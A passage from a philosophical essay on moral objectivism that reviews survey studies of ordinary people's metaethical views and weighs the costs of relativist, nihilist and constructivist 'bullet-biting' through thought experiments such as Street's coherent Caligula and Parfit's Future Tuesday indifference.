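Children in both age groups tended to deny that God could change widely shared morality, for example by making it okay to stomp on someone's foot. Both groups' average scores for these moral views were clearly below the midpoint of 4.5. Children aged 4 to 6 also tended to deny that God could change physical facts, and they did not reliably distinguish between the three kinds of claim. Children aged 7 to 9 were undecided on average about physical facts, but much surer that God could not change widely shared morality. These two scores differed by about one standard deviation.

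The older children's answers are more informative. A four-year-old who thinks God can't make stomping okay and can't make germs bigger than houses may just find it hard to imagine things being otherwise. Young children also confuse the impossible with the immoral. In one experiment that Reinecke and Solomon mention, preschoolers judged it wrong for a child to float in the air while playing basketball. The older children seem more willing to imagine God making snow hotter than fire, but they still doubt that God could make it okay to hurt someone's foot.

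The children may have been answering a different question, about whether a good God *would* do such a thing. Reinecke and Solomon think this unlikely, partly because children learn more about God's goodness as they grow up, yet the two age groups gave similar answers about widely shared morality. But they can't rule it out, because they didn't ask the children to explain their answers. Even if the children understood the question, their answers mainly count against divine command theory. A child could think that hitting is wrong because people can't stand it, and that God has no say in this.

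### When permission does change the verdict

Turiel's stories were about the sort of harm that happens in a playground. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) point out that researchers had used such stories even with imprisoned psychopathic murderers. For their own study, they recruited 1,635 adults online and gave them a wider range of harms to judge. Each participant read two versions of a story and said whether the act was OK in each. In six of the nine pairs, the versions differed in whether an authority had forbidden the act.

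| Act | OK when not forbidden | OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees in mock interrogations | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that people don't always judge harmful acts independently of authority. That seems right, and it usefully corrects the playground studies. But in half of these cases, at least 78% of people would not call the act OK even when nobody had forbidden it. Some of the acts for which permission made the most difference also had a purpose. The sergeant wants to prepare commandos for capture, and the teacher wants to stop a boy who keeps hitting other children, whereas torturing infants for fun has no such purpose.

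A forbidden act may also seem worse because it is disobedient. The sergeant who abuses trainees against orders is both cruel and disobedient. But disobedience can't be the whole explanation. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* describes four experiments in which people rated identical acts as more wrong when they were illegal, even after reading that the person had broken the law unintentionally. One of the experiments also varied whether local residents found the behaviour acceptable, and legality still affected people's judgements, so adults apparently give the law some moral weight of its own.

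Another of Kelly and colleagues' stories is closer to a case of universal approval. An officer on a cargo ship 300 years ago gives a sailor five lashes for being drunk on duty. According to the story, no law forbade whipping at the time and "almost everyone thought" it an appropriate punishment. In the other version, the same thing happens on an American ship in 2004. Many participants thought the whipping was OK 300 years ago but not in 2004. The difference was much smaller for slavery, which 11% said was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said was OK in the American South.

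The whipping result is the study's best evidence that widespread approval can change people's verdicts. This evidence is limited because the two ships differ in more than whether people approve of whipping. Participants may have supposed that officers 300 years ago had few other ways to keep order at sea. They may also have been judging the officer rather than the act, since we often excuse people for sharing the mistakes of their time. The order in which participants read the two versions also affected their answers to most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues say they are unsure how to interpret this.

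Some of the Orthodox Jewish children whom Nucci and Turiel studied thought that certain religious rules did not depend on authority, although breaking them harmed nobody. This finding makes the test look less reliable, because if children can regard a religious rule this way, then regarding a rule as independent of authority doesn't require any insight into harm.

### Asking adults who is mistaken

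Most studies of adults have used disagreements. The best-known is a 2008 study by the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, which Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, describe in detail. A participant who had agreed, for example, that it is bad to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday would learn that somebody else had denied it. The participant then chose one of these answers:

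- The other person is surely mistaken.
- Possibly neither of you is mistaken.
- You could be mistaken and the other person correct.
- Other.

Goodwin and Darley counted an answer as objectivist only if the participant said the other person was surely mistaken. Nearly 30% of the answers counted as subjectivist. The results varied greatly with the issue. Most people gave objectivist answers about the bank robbery but not about stem cell research. Jennifer Cole Wright and colleagues later used the same questions but let participants decide which statements were moral. The share of objectivist answers ranged from 5% to 85%, depending on the statement. Many researchers have concluded that ordinary people are "metaethical pluralists", who treat some moral questions as objective and others as not.

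According to an interview in PsyPost's *Even young children can distinguish different kinds moral beliefs*, both adults and 4- to 6-year-olds were more likely to say that only one person could be right about whether hitting is okay than about whether a kind lie is okay.

Goodwin and Darley's scoring clearly errs by counting the answer "I could be mistaken and the other person correct" as evidence against objectivism. That answer hardly makes someone a subjectivist, and objectivists especially should be ready to admit that they may be wrong about morality. Some relativists would also be scored as objectivists, because a cultural relativist will think that when two people from the same culture disagree, one of them must be mistaken about what that culture's standards imply.

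A deeper problem is that people may not understand the question. Goodwin and Darley asked participants why they thought the other person disagreed, and excluded 7 of the 102 explanations because those participants didn't think the disagreement was real. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Bush and Moss (2020) reviewed 100 of the same explanations and found that only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to a difference in moral attitudes. Another 44% attributed it to something else, and 15% were unclear. One participant, considering whether it is wrong to fire a gun into a crowd on a city street, suggested that the other person might be thinking of protecting people from a threat.

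That participant could reasonably say that neither person is mistaken, because the two are thinking about different acts. That answer would look like relativism in the results, but an objectivist could give it too. Bush did the coding himself, and another reader would probably sort some explanations differently, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 7% and 44%.

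Misunderstanding may also explain why people look more relativist when they consider disagreements with someone very different from them. Sarkissian and colleagues found in 2011 that people were more willing to say that both sides could be right when one side came from a warrior tribe, or was an alien who cared only about making pentagons. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that participants doubted the alien properly understood what it was judging. When they changed the design to address this, they found high rates of objectivism. They propose that people are objectivists about harmful acts that they see as unjust. If so, we should expect people to be objectivists about torturing infants for fun, whether or not they are objectivists about stem cell research.

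### Teaching people the question first

People may misunderstand questions about objectivity, so in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, Pölzler and Wright (2019) tried explaining them to 172 people, about half of them students and the rest online workers. They explained the difference between moral claims, such as "eating meat is morally wrong", and claims about the nature of morality. They then tested participants' understanding and repeated the explanation for those who hadn't grasped it. The survey took 45 minutes on average. The researchers excluded 55 people for reasons such as rushing, failing the checks or copying their explanations from Wikipedia, which left 117.

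These participants chose between theories of morality, then between comparisons, metaphors and interpretations of disagreements. They also judged disagreements about particular issues such as abortion and racial discrimination. Their answers denied that moral truth is objective 77% of the time on the general questions and 89% of the time on the particular issues. Half of the participants gave such answers almost without exception, and none consistently answered that moral truth is objective.

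One of the theories people could choose was a fairly exact statement of objectivism, that a wrong act would still be wrong even if you, or most of your culture, thought otherwise. Only 20% chose it. The table gives the figures for this task and for another in which the same people said what morality is most like.

| View | Chosen as a theory | Chosen as a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | 20% | 10% (science or mathematics) |
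| Dependence on God's will | 12% | 11% (religion) |
| Cultural relativism | 27% | 46% (social conventions) |
| Subjectivism | 7% | 28% (personal taste) |
| Error theory | 4% | 3% (superstition) |
| Expressivism | 30% | 3% (exclamations) |

Pölzler and Wright report 32% for realism in the theory task, counting the view based on God's will as a kind of realism. Choosing at random would give almost the same result, about a third, because two of the six answers were realist. The participants weren't choosing at random, since they strongly preferred some non-objectivist theories to others, but their preferences were not very stable. Support for expressivism fell from 30% to 3% when the question changed from a theory to a comparison, and only 18 of the 117 people chose the same view in all four general tasks. It seems more likely that most of them had no settled theory than that they were all convinced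 anti-realists.

Among those who regarded racial discrimination as a moral issue, only about 2% gave a realist answer. Another 41% said that if two people from the same culture disagreed about it, one must be wrong, but that two people from different cultures could both be right if each agreed with their own culture. Goodwin and Darley's method would have counted this second group as objectivists. When Pölzler and Wright rescored their own data on that principle, the realist share for particular issues rose from 11% to 40%, which supports their suspicion that the older studies exaggerated objectivism.

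Their method may have exaggerated how common relativism is. They acknowledge that their list of issues left out the most extreme wrongs, such as murder and rape, and that long explanations and strict checks may have selected for unusually reflective people. Four of the six theories were also anti-realist, which could have influenced participants if they took the number of theories on each side as a sign of how plausible it was. Still, the results count against some philosophers' claim that ordinary people are obviously objectivists.

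### Error, progress and knowledge

Objectivists think that everyone in the universal-approval case is making a moral mistake. In *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022) asked 409 people, nearly all American, whether such mistakes are possible, and in what sense. Participants could say that a person can fail to grasp the objective truth about a question, can only fail to grasp their own or their culture's beliefs about it, or that error is impossible. They also answered similar questions about moral progress and moral knowledge. Some answered about morality in general and others about nine moral statements, including one about selling children on the internet. For comparison, everyone also answered questions about science, social conventions and personal preferences.

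Pölzler and colleagues then repeated the study with 99 philosophers and philosophy students from several countries, and asked them to set aside the theories they had learned. The table gives the percentage of answers that allow for *objective* error.

| Subject | Lay people, in general | Lay people, particular statements | Philosophers, in general | Philosophers, particular statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
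| Morality | 45% | 28% | 51% | 30% |
| Social conventions | 51% | 28% | 40% | 20% |
| Personal preferences | 43% | 23% | 33% | 17% |
| Science | 78% | 46% | 87% | 79% |

The results for progress and knowledge were similar. Lay people treated morality as much less objective than science and about as objective as conventions. Philosophers distinguished morality from conventions and preferences somewhat more, but they too usually did not endorse objectivism.

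These figures are less troubling for objectivists because the lay answers about science are so strange. The scientific statements were that the earth is flat, that Boston is farther north than Miami and that the chemical formula for water is H₂O, and in more than half of their answers lay people denied that anyone can be objectively mistaken about them. Pölzler and colleagues reply that this finding may be real, since other studies have also found a good deal of non-objectivism about science. That is possible, but it seems more likely that many people did not understand "failing to grasp the objective truth" as the researchers meant it. Few people who accept that maps are accurate would think that Boston's position depends on what they believe. The philosophers' answers about science make much more sense, so their lower figures for morality probably deserve more weight.

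A larger poll of professional philosophers, the 2020 PhilPapers Survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, had a quite different result. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The two results are less inconsistent than they seem, because Pölzler and colleagues included students and asked for everyday assumptions, while Bourget and Chalmers asked for considered views. They also left "moral realism" undefined. Some philosophers, such as Sayre-McCord, apply the term to relativism too, so the 62% may include people who would not call moral truth stance-independent.

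### Sounding tolerant

People may also choose their answers partly for the impression they make. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) examined what people think of objectivists and relativists. In the first two studies, participants judged relativists to be more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, to have better moral character and to be more desirable company, but they judged objectivists to be more serious about morality. In a third study, these judgements depended on whether the person being judged agreed with the participant about the issue.

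In surveys, "you could both be right" may be a polite way of saying "I wouldn't quarrel with you about it". In their fourth study, Moss and colleagues asked participants to answer in whatever way would impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. The participants adjusted how objectivist they sounded, so people know which answer will please whom. But in the fifth study, telling participants that such a person would evaluate them made no difference. Moss and colleagues allow that this may not have made anyone worry about their reputation, or that reputation may have less influence than they expected. A wish to seem tolerant could plausibly distort survey answers, but this has not yet been shown.

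Moss and colleagues also discuss an earlier finding by Goodwin and Darley that people are more likely to treat a moral issue as objective when they believe almost everyone agrees about it. They may be taking agreement as a sign that there is a fact to agree about. If people in W, the world where everyone approves of the torture, had the same tendency, they would probably feel that the torture was *objectively* fine. Their verdict would then feel objective to them, just as ours does to us, but at least one of the two verdicts would not be objectively correct.

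### How both sets of answers can be right

Some objectivists think that surveys like these miss the point. The philosopher David Brink wrote that his appeal to common sense was "not a prediction about the likely results of a Gallup poll". He was appealing to what people presuppose when they think and argue about morality, whether or not they would put it that way. The distinction is reasonable, but objectivists still need evidence for what people presuppose. Pölzler and colleagues mention studies that used brain imaging and the speed of people's associations to avoid asking them for a theory, and these also tended towards non-objectivism. PsyPost's *Moral absolutism explains support for bans better than conservative or liberal ideology* does describe an experiment in which time pressure made participants more likely to agree with absolute moral statements. But relativists can be strict about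 their own rules, so absolutism in this sense need not involve any belief in stance-independent truth.

Enoch's tests can also show what people presuppose, and Pölzler and Wright note in their review that researchers have turned some of them into survey questions. In a small sample of 94 people, 69% said that sex discrimination, or some other act they thought wrong, would still be wrong if our beliefs and practices had been different. Enoch is therefore right about most people's answers, but the other 31% said the act would not be wrong, an answer he expects his readers to find plainly mistaken. They said this even though they had just read that smoking would still cause cancer whatever we believed.

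Although 69% said "still wrong", only 20% of Pölzler and Wright's participants chose objectivism. The samples and wording differed, but a person can also consistently say "still wrong" and reject objectivism, as a relativist who judges W by our actual attitudes does.

| What a person takes wrongness to depend on | Still wrong if a teacher allows hitting? | Still wrong if everyone approves of torture? | Is wrongness stance-independent? |
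|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's attitudes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The attitudes we actually have | Yes | Yes | No |
| The attitudes of the society in question | Yes | No | No |
| The permission of whoever is in charge | No | No | No |

Turiel's question about the teacher can rule out only the view in the bottom row. Most children reject that view, and so do most adults when the act is cruel enough and has no excuse. Enoch's question can also rule out the view that wrongness depends on the attitudes of the society concerned. Neither question can distinguish between the views in the top two rows.

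Pölzler and Wright's theory task has no suitable answer for a relativist who goes by our actual attitudes. Such relativists will reject the subjectivist theory on the list, which held that an act would not be wrong if you did not believe it to be wrong. They can't accept the objectivist theory either, because it included the claim that moral facts are independent of what anybody thinks, so the survey will misdescribe them whichever they choose. To find out how many people hold such a view, researchers would have to ask two separate questions, one about the torture in W and one about what its wrongness depends on.

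## Biting the bullet and what it costs

A philosopher can grant that nearly everyone would call the torture in W wrong, find that verdict as compelling as anyone does, and still maintain that it is false. Philosophers call this biting the bullet, which means keeping a theory and accepting a consequence of it that seems plainly false. Dennett (1987), in *The Philosophical Lexicon*, a joke dictionary that makes words out of philosophers' surnames, offers the verb "outsmart" for it. To outsmart opponents is to embrace the conclusion of their reductio ad absurdum, an argument meant to refute a view by deriving something absurd from it. The speaker in the sample sentence boasts, "I agreed that it was sometimes just to hang an innocent man." (The surname belongs to J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian who admitted that his theory could have this result.)

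Biting the bullet breaks no rule of logic, though the joke makes it look like cheating. Suppose both sides accept that if agent relativism is true, the torture in W is permissible. A critic who is sure that the torture isn't permissible can validly conclude that agent relativism is false, and an agent relativist who is sure of the theory can validly conclude that the torture is permissible. The lexicon has a separate entry, to "beg the frege", for people who admit that their position is inconsistent and hold on to it anyway. Bullet-biters' beliefs are consistent, even though one of those beliefs is very hard to accept.

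### Denying the consequence and explaining the intuition away

Biting the bullet means accepting a theory's unwelcome consequence, and people often confuse it with denying that the theory has that consequence. Travis Talks makes such a denial in defence of subjectivism. On Talks's account, subjectivism is a view about what people are doing when they call things right or wrong, so it has no moral implications. A subjectivist who hates cruelty can therefore condemn the torture in W without biting any bullet. If the denial is correct, subjectivists give up nothing by making it, though they may then have a different bullet to bite. Talks still has to accept that a Nazi who calls the Holocaust good says something true.

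A theorist can instead explain the intuition away, accepting the consequence but giving a reason why it would seem false even if it were true. Talks does this with the Nazi case. "The Nazis were right about some things" is obviously true, since they must have had some true beliefs, yet most people would hesitate to say it because it sounds like a defense of Nazism. Talks suspects that much of our resistance to subjectivism has the same source.

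We can test an explanation like this by removing the supposed cause of the intuition and seeing whether the intuition disappears. If someone adds "for example, that Paris is in France" to the sentence about the Nazis, the discomfort disappears. It is less clear that the intuition disappears for "the torture in W is permissible". An agent relativist can add "and I find it revolting" to remove any suggestion of approval, but the claim still seems false.

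Anyone who explains an intuition away has to admit that it has some force. Mark Schroeder, who thinks that our reasons for action depend on our desires, acknowledged that some apparent counterexamples to this theory were intuitively powerful and tried to explain why. The objectivist Derek Parfit took this as a sign that Schroeder didn't really accept the theory. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, Schroeder calls this "paltry evidence" and says that Parfit's reasoning would imply a pessimistic vision of philosophical progress. Schroeder is surely right, because otherwise no philosopher could admit that an objection to a view has force and still believe the view.

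In practice, most bullet-biters also try to explain the intuition away. A partial explanation doesn't make the bullet disappear, but it makes it smaller.

### Three bullets

An agent relativist has to accept that the torturer in W does nothing wrong, because the torturer's society permits the torture. This is itself a moral verdict, and it makes torturing infants morally permissible, like whistling. The view also implies that anyone in W who begins to object is mistaken, as is an abolitionist in a slaveholding society.

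Nihilism is milder than relativism in one respect, because the nihilist doesn't call torturing infants permissible. But the nihilist has to accept that it is not wrong even in our world, and that no massacre in history was wrong either.

Sharon Street accepts that a perfectly consistent torturer could have no reason to stop. She is a constructivist who thinks that a judgement about what someone has reason to do is correct if it survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other values. Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist who follows Kant, defends morality by arguing that anyone who values anything at all is committed to certain moral judgements. If she is right, there can't be such a torturer. Street follows Hume and thinks that valuing something doesn't by itself commit a person to any particular moral judgement. As the philosopher Kenneth Walden summarises her view, if you are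 coherently indifferent to other people's suffering, there is "no ground for saying" that you have a reason to ease it.

### Street's coherent Caligula

The test case for this view is an imaginary Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard invented and named after the Roman emperor. He wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what his victims feel, he makes no mistakes in reasoning, and he values nothing that his cruelty would damage. Street's view leads to its verdict in a few steps:

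1. What a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values and the non-moral facts.
2. Caligula's values, together with the facts, support torturing people.
3. None of his other values counts against it.
4. So Caligula has reason to torture people, and no reason not to.

If an opponent says that Caligula must be missing something, Street can ask what it is. Caligula has no false beliefs about his victims and has committed no fallacy, so the opponent can only answer that he fails to see a moral truth that doesn't depend on his values. Street doesn't believe in such truths, and she therefore accepts line 4.

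Street also tries to reduce the shock. Her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* discusses characters like Caligula, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", and argues that we rarely imagine them properly. When we hear about Caligula, we picture the emperor or some other human sadist. But a human sadist usually wants many other things, such as friends, safety and self-respect, and probably feels some sympathy that he has to suppress. On Street's own theory, he may well have reason to stop. Our conviction that "Caligula" has a reason not to torture anyone may therefore be correct about the man we are picturing. If we remove all his sympathy, his wish for company and any other values that might conflict with torture, the result resembles an alien visitor more than a wicked man. Street thinks that once we imagine this being fully, it no longer seems outrageous to say that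 it has no reason to spare us.

Several of Harman's students agreed that it would not be wrong for his Martians to harm us, which gives her some support. But making Caligula more alien doesn't change what happens to the infant. If we were shocked by the thought that the infant's agony doesn't matter, that thought can still shock us however vividly we imagine the torturer.

The argument also depends on coherent cruelty being rare among human beings. This matters for W, which contains ordinary people who happen to approve of the torture. Street can say that most of them love some infants and that, if they thought it through, their own values would give them reason to spare the others. That may be true, but many people in history have been gentle with their own children and brutal to other people's, apparently without much inner conflict. If some of them would have remained so after perfect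 reflection, Street has to say that these people, who were human beings and not aliens, had no reason to stop.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Someone who accepts Street's verdict on Caligula has to accept similar verdicts about cases unrelated to morality. The best-known case is from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be his and will be just as bad as on any other day. Parfit thought that this preference was irrational. On Street's view, the man has no reason to choose differently if his values are coherent.

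*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* takes its title from this man, and Street defends him much as she defends Caligula. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, describes her two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's attitude changes at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets his choice. His earlier self plots to hurt his Tuesday self, who tries to escape, and they are almost like two people at war. In the other, the man stays indifferent during Tuesday itself. Street calls him Indy. He regards his Tuesday pains with detachment, somewhat as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals, and it isn't obvious that he suffers. If he doesn't, scheduling painful operations for Tuesdays seems quite sensible.

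Chappell replies that this changes the case, because Parfit's man is supposed to care about the day and not about how the pain feels. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on knowing what day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it was Tuesday. His pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may just be avoiding suffering like everyone else.

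To separate the two, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions on a machine that can produce any experience:

- On Tuesday, the machine will give the man intense suffering, exactly as it would feel on any other day. If necessary, it will make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself.
- On Wednesday, it will give him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses the Wednesday session, he was never truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays. If he chooses the Tuesday session, he seems just as irrational as Parfit's man did before Street filled in the details.

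This is a good objection, and it also applies to Caligula. When we imagine a strange character in detail and find him more reasonable, we should check whether we have understood the original case better or replaced it with an easier one. A Caligula who understood suffering no better than a shark does would be less shocking, but he would be a different character from the Caligula who knows exactly what his victims feel.

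### The man who wants to eat a car

Adelstein uses cases like Parfit's against anti-realists in general. In the debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagines a man who wants to eat a car, even though he knows it will hurt and he won't enjoy it. He also imagines a four-year-old who will accept great agony later for a triangular cookie, and people who procrastinate, starve themselves or want to torture themselves. He thinks they are all plainly irrational, even if they know the relevant facts, and that anti-realists can't say so.

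These examples vary in strength. Someone who procrastinates usually wants the work finished and will regret the delay, so even if reasons depend on a person's own values, we can criticise the procrastinator for acting against those values. The same goes for most people who starve themselves to be thin. The man with the car is a better example because nothing else he wants seems to count against the meal. Even so, an actual man would probably want to avoid the hospital. On that view, he has no reason to refrain only if we remove that desire and every other like it, and Street will say that he is then as alien as Caligula.

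Schroeder's theory has the opposite problem, because it gives ordinary people a reason to eat their cars, namely that cars contain iron. Schroeder admits this in *Slaves of the Passions* and explains our surprise by pointing out that we usually mention only reasons worth considering. Saying "there is a reason to eat your car" therefore suggests a fairly good reason, and this is an extremely bad one. This explanation removes most of the absurdity. Street would find it harder to use, because she has to say that the man in Adelstein's example has *no* reason to avoid the pain, not that he has a weak one.

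These cases aren't a problem for everyone who bites the bullet. An agent relativist may hold that morality depends on a society's standards but prudence doesn't, and so agree with Parfit that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The cases are harder for a nihilist who argues that nobody has reasons that bind them whatever they want. That nihilist must say that the man who wants to eat a car, like the torturer, has no such reason to refrain. Companions-in-guilt arguments raise a similar problem for the nihilist about reasons for belief.

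### Which intuitions are left

A more general problem is that biting the bullet may weaken the case for the philosopher's own premises. Few intuitions are stronger than the intuition that torturing infants is wrong. If a philosopher may set it aside, it is unclear which intuitions are strong enough to support a theory. Harman's premise about whom moral demands apply to and the error theorist's premise about categorical reasons both look plausible, but hardly anyone is as sure of them as they are that such torture is wrong.

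Bullet-biters also can't fairly raise certain objections to other views. Dennett's lexicon also has a verb, "to geach", for holding on to a view despite difficulties that you would quickly judge fatal in an opponent's position. An agent relativist does something like this if they accept that torture is permissible in W but reject utilitarianism because it permits hanging an innocent man.

An error theorist can answer part of the complaint. Competent speakers' reactions help to determine what their words mean, so their intuitions about what "wrong" means are evidence about its meaning. Intuitions about which acts *are* wrong have no such connection to the facts. An error theorist can therefore consistently doubt those intuitions while relying on intuition for the claim that wrongness involves binding reasons. But this doesn't justify the further claim that there are no such reasons. Error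 theorists usually defend that claim by appealing to a preference for simpler theories, and this preference itself merely seems right when we think about it.

### What nihilists should do with moral talk

Nihilists also have a practical problem. If every claim that an act is wrong is untrue, should they go on making such claims? Philosophers call this the "Now What?" problem. The table shows how four policies would apply when a nihilist meets someone about to torture an infant.

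| Policy | What the nihilist says | What the nihilist believes |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish moral talk | "Stop, or I'll make you" | Nothing is wrong |
| Treat it as a useful fiction | "That's wrong", as if within a story | Nothing is wrong |
| Go on believing it | "That's wrong", sincerely | It is wrong, except when thinking about philosophy |
| Replace it | "That's wrong", in a new sense | It is wrong in the new sense |

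Abolitionists point out that moral language can do harm, for example by making quarrels more bitter and by giving people's wishes an authority they lack. Dines examines abolitionist proposals by the philosophers Russell Blackford and Joel Marks. An abolitionist can still say anything about the torture that doesn't require moral words, including that it is agonising and that people hate it, but may have to stop calling those people "decent".

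Joyce recommends treating morality as a fiction, and he compares this to a way of thinking about exercise. Someone who wants to stay fit may do better by thinking "I *must* do fifty sit-ups" than by admitting that forty-nine would be just as good, because each small exception makes the next one easier. Similarly, thinking of theft as simply forbidden may help people resist temptations that would harm them in the long run. The thought would probably work less well for someone who constantly remembered that it was make-believe, so Joyce wants people to immerse themselves in the fiction and step outside it only when thinking critically.

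Olson suggests that nihilists should keep their moral beliefs in everyday life and attend to the error theory only when doing philosophy. This preserves the motivating force of moral belief, but nihilists who do this will hold contradictory beliefs, and most of the time they will believe something they have concluded is false.

Those who want to replace moral talk redefine "wrong", for example as "forbidden by standards we all have reason to support", so that some acts really are wrong. This brings their view close to those of Harman and Lewis.

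Dines doubts that abolition or replacement fits the error theorists' own reasons for their theory, and uses this difficulty to argue against nihilism. The simplest form of this "objection from loss" is that if every moral claim is untrue, then it is in some sense illegitimate to adopt an ethical point of view. But it isn't illegitimate in any sense, because we can't live without ethical thinking, so not every moral claim is untrue. Dines doesn't claim that this proves objectivism, but suggests that the usual arguments for nihilism reveal errors only in particular parts of morality, as a utilitarian might think that talk of moral rights is a mistake.

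The weak point is the inference that ethical thought is legitimate in every sense because we need it. People may be unable to do without beliefs that are false. A nihilist can also agree that we can't avoid asking how to live, and say that we can answer by considering what we care about, without supposing that anything binds us whether or not we care about it.

### Does relativism make people behave worse?

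Critics sometimes fear that people who stop believing in objective morality will behave badly. Rai and Holyoak tested this in *Exposure to Moral Relativism Compromises Moral Behavior* (2013). In one experiment, people who had read an argument for relativism were more likely to cheat in a raffle than people who had read an argument for moral absolutism. In another, people exposed to relativism were more willing to commit petty theft.

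In *Moral Realism as Moral Motivation* (2013), Young and Durwin had fundraisers ask people in the street to donate to charity. Some passers-by first heard a question suggesting that certain things are simply right or wrong wherever you come from. They were about twice as likely to give as people who heard no such question. A question suggesting that there are no absolute answers made little difference. So the study gives some evidence that thinking about objective morality improves behaviour, but none that thinking about its absence worsens it.

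These results need replication before we can rely on them much. A similar and more famous finding, that people cheat more after reading an argument against free will, did not hold up when other researchers repeated the experiment. Also, if people misunderstand questions about moral objectivity as often as Bush and Moss think, a passage in favour of relativism may just suggest to readers that the experimenters are relaxed about rules, rather than change what readers believe about the nature of moral truth.

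A large and reliable effect would be a reason to be careful about how we teach relativism, but it would not be evidence that relativism is false. We also can't learn much from the experiments about philosophers who have been relativists or nihilists for decades and have had time to work out that their theory doesn't imply that they should cheat.

### Hating torture without calling it objectively wrong

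The most natural reply for someone who bites the bullet is that nothing in the theory prevents anyone from opposing torture. Travis Talks answers critics who find it arbitrary for a subjectivist to impose personal preferences on others. Talks likes a certain vegan pesto and doesn't force anyone else to eat it, but does try to stop people from causing suffering. According to Talks, the difference is a strong desire for others not to cause suffering and no desire for them to eat pesto, and objectivity has nothing to do with it. Tolerance would be no less arbitrary, because it also depends on the attitudes a person happens to have.

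Talks also accuses objectivists of having a strange psychology. Factory farms are upsetting because the animals suffer, but objectivists talk as if they cared about the suffering only because it breaks a moral law. This is unfair to most objectivists, who can hate the suffering for its own sake and also think it is wrong to cause it. But the defence works, because a nihilist parent will protect an infant as fiercely as any other parent, and Street can join everyone else in locking Caligula up.

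The reply doesn't remove the intuition that the torture really *is* wrong. Street can call Caligula cruel and resist him, but she can't say that he is overlooking a reason he has.

### Pricing a bullet

Bullet-biters also reply that every theory has some implausible consequences, so we should compare theories on all of them taken together. Counting the consequences or looking only at the worst one isn't enough. Suppose a theory has one consequence that you are 95% sure is false. You should then give the theory at most a 5% chance of being true. A rival theory has five consequences, and you are 60% sure that each is false. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the rival does worse even though each of its consequences is less implausible. But if the five are either all true or all false, the limit is 40%, and the rival may do much better.

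When a theory has an unwelcome consequence, it therefore helps to ask how sure we are that the consequence is false, whether anyone can explain that confidence away, and what we would have to accept if we chose a rival theory.

The agent relativist's bullet does badly on all of them. We are very sure that the torture in W would not be permissible. The relativist might say that we judge W by our own standards out of habit, but Enoch's top hats count against that explanation. The nearest rival, appraiser relativism, is also fairly easy to accept. Appraiser relativists keep the idea that morality depends on standards and can still condemn the torture. They have to accept that people in W speak truly when they call it fine, or at least judge correctly by their own standards, but many people will find this easier to believe than that the torture is permissible. Preferring agent relativism therefore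 requires a special reason, such as Harman's argument about what people can rationally accept, and that argument leads to a bullet much like Street's.

Nihilists have the hardest conclusion to accept, because they must deny that torture is wrong in our world, and we are surer that it is wrong here than we are of any verdict about an imagined world. They can explain part of our resistance through conversational implicature and evolution, but considerable resistance remains. However, they don't have to believe in reasons that bind people regardless of what they want, and someone who finds such reasons incredible may prefer nihilism for that. Nihilism becomes less attractive if the argument against these reasons also rules out reasons to believe what the evidence supports.

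Street's bullet is smaller than either. Many people who are certain that Caligula's cruelty is terrible are much less certain whether he "has a reason" to stop, which is partly a question about how philosophers use the word. Her appeal to how alien he is explains some of the remaining shock, but not the part that concerns his victims. Objectivists face a difficulty too, because they say that Caligula misses a truth he could not discover by learning more facts about the world or by reasoning better from his own values. Street asks how they know that they are not the ones who have missed it. Her verdicts on the man who ignores Tuesdays and the man who eats a car add less to the implausibility of her view than they seem to, because they follow from the same claim as her verdict on Caligula, that reasons depend on a person's values. Someone who comes to accept that claim will find all three verdicts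 easier to believe. But someone who can't believe that Parfit's man has no reason to avoid agony on Tuesday has grounds to reject what Street says about Caligula without relying on a moral intuition.

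## What objectivism must accept in turn

Objectivists say that Caligula misses a moral truth that doesn't depend on his values. In the universal-approval case, people's attitudes change and objectivists hold the moral facts fixed. We can reverse the test by holding attitudes fixed and changing the facts. Suppose that we all still hate the torture of infants, but the stance-independent moral facts require it. Should we then torture them? An objectivist who answers yes sounds monstrous, and one who answers no seems to value something else above moral truth.

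### The stone tablet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, poses the reversed test in a 2008 blog post, *The Moral Void*. He imagines that morality is written on a stone tablet in the structure of the universe, and that someone reads it and finds "Pain Is Good". He asks readers what they would have hoped to find there, and suggests that they do that instead. He had earlier proposed a job-interview question, "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?" Candidates who tick "no" have to explain when they would refuse to do the right thing, and those who tick "yes" have to say how inherently right it would need to be, and for how many babies.

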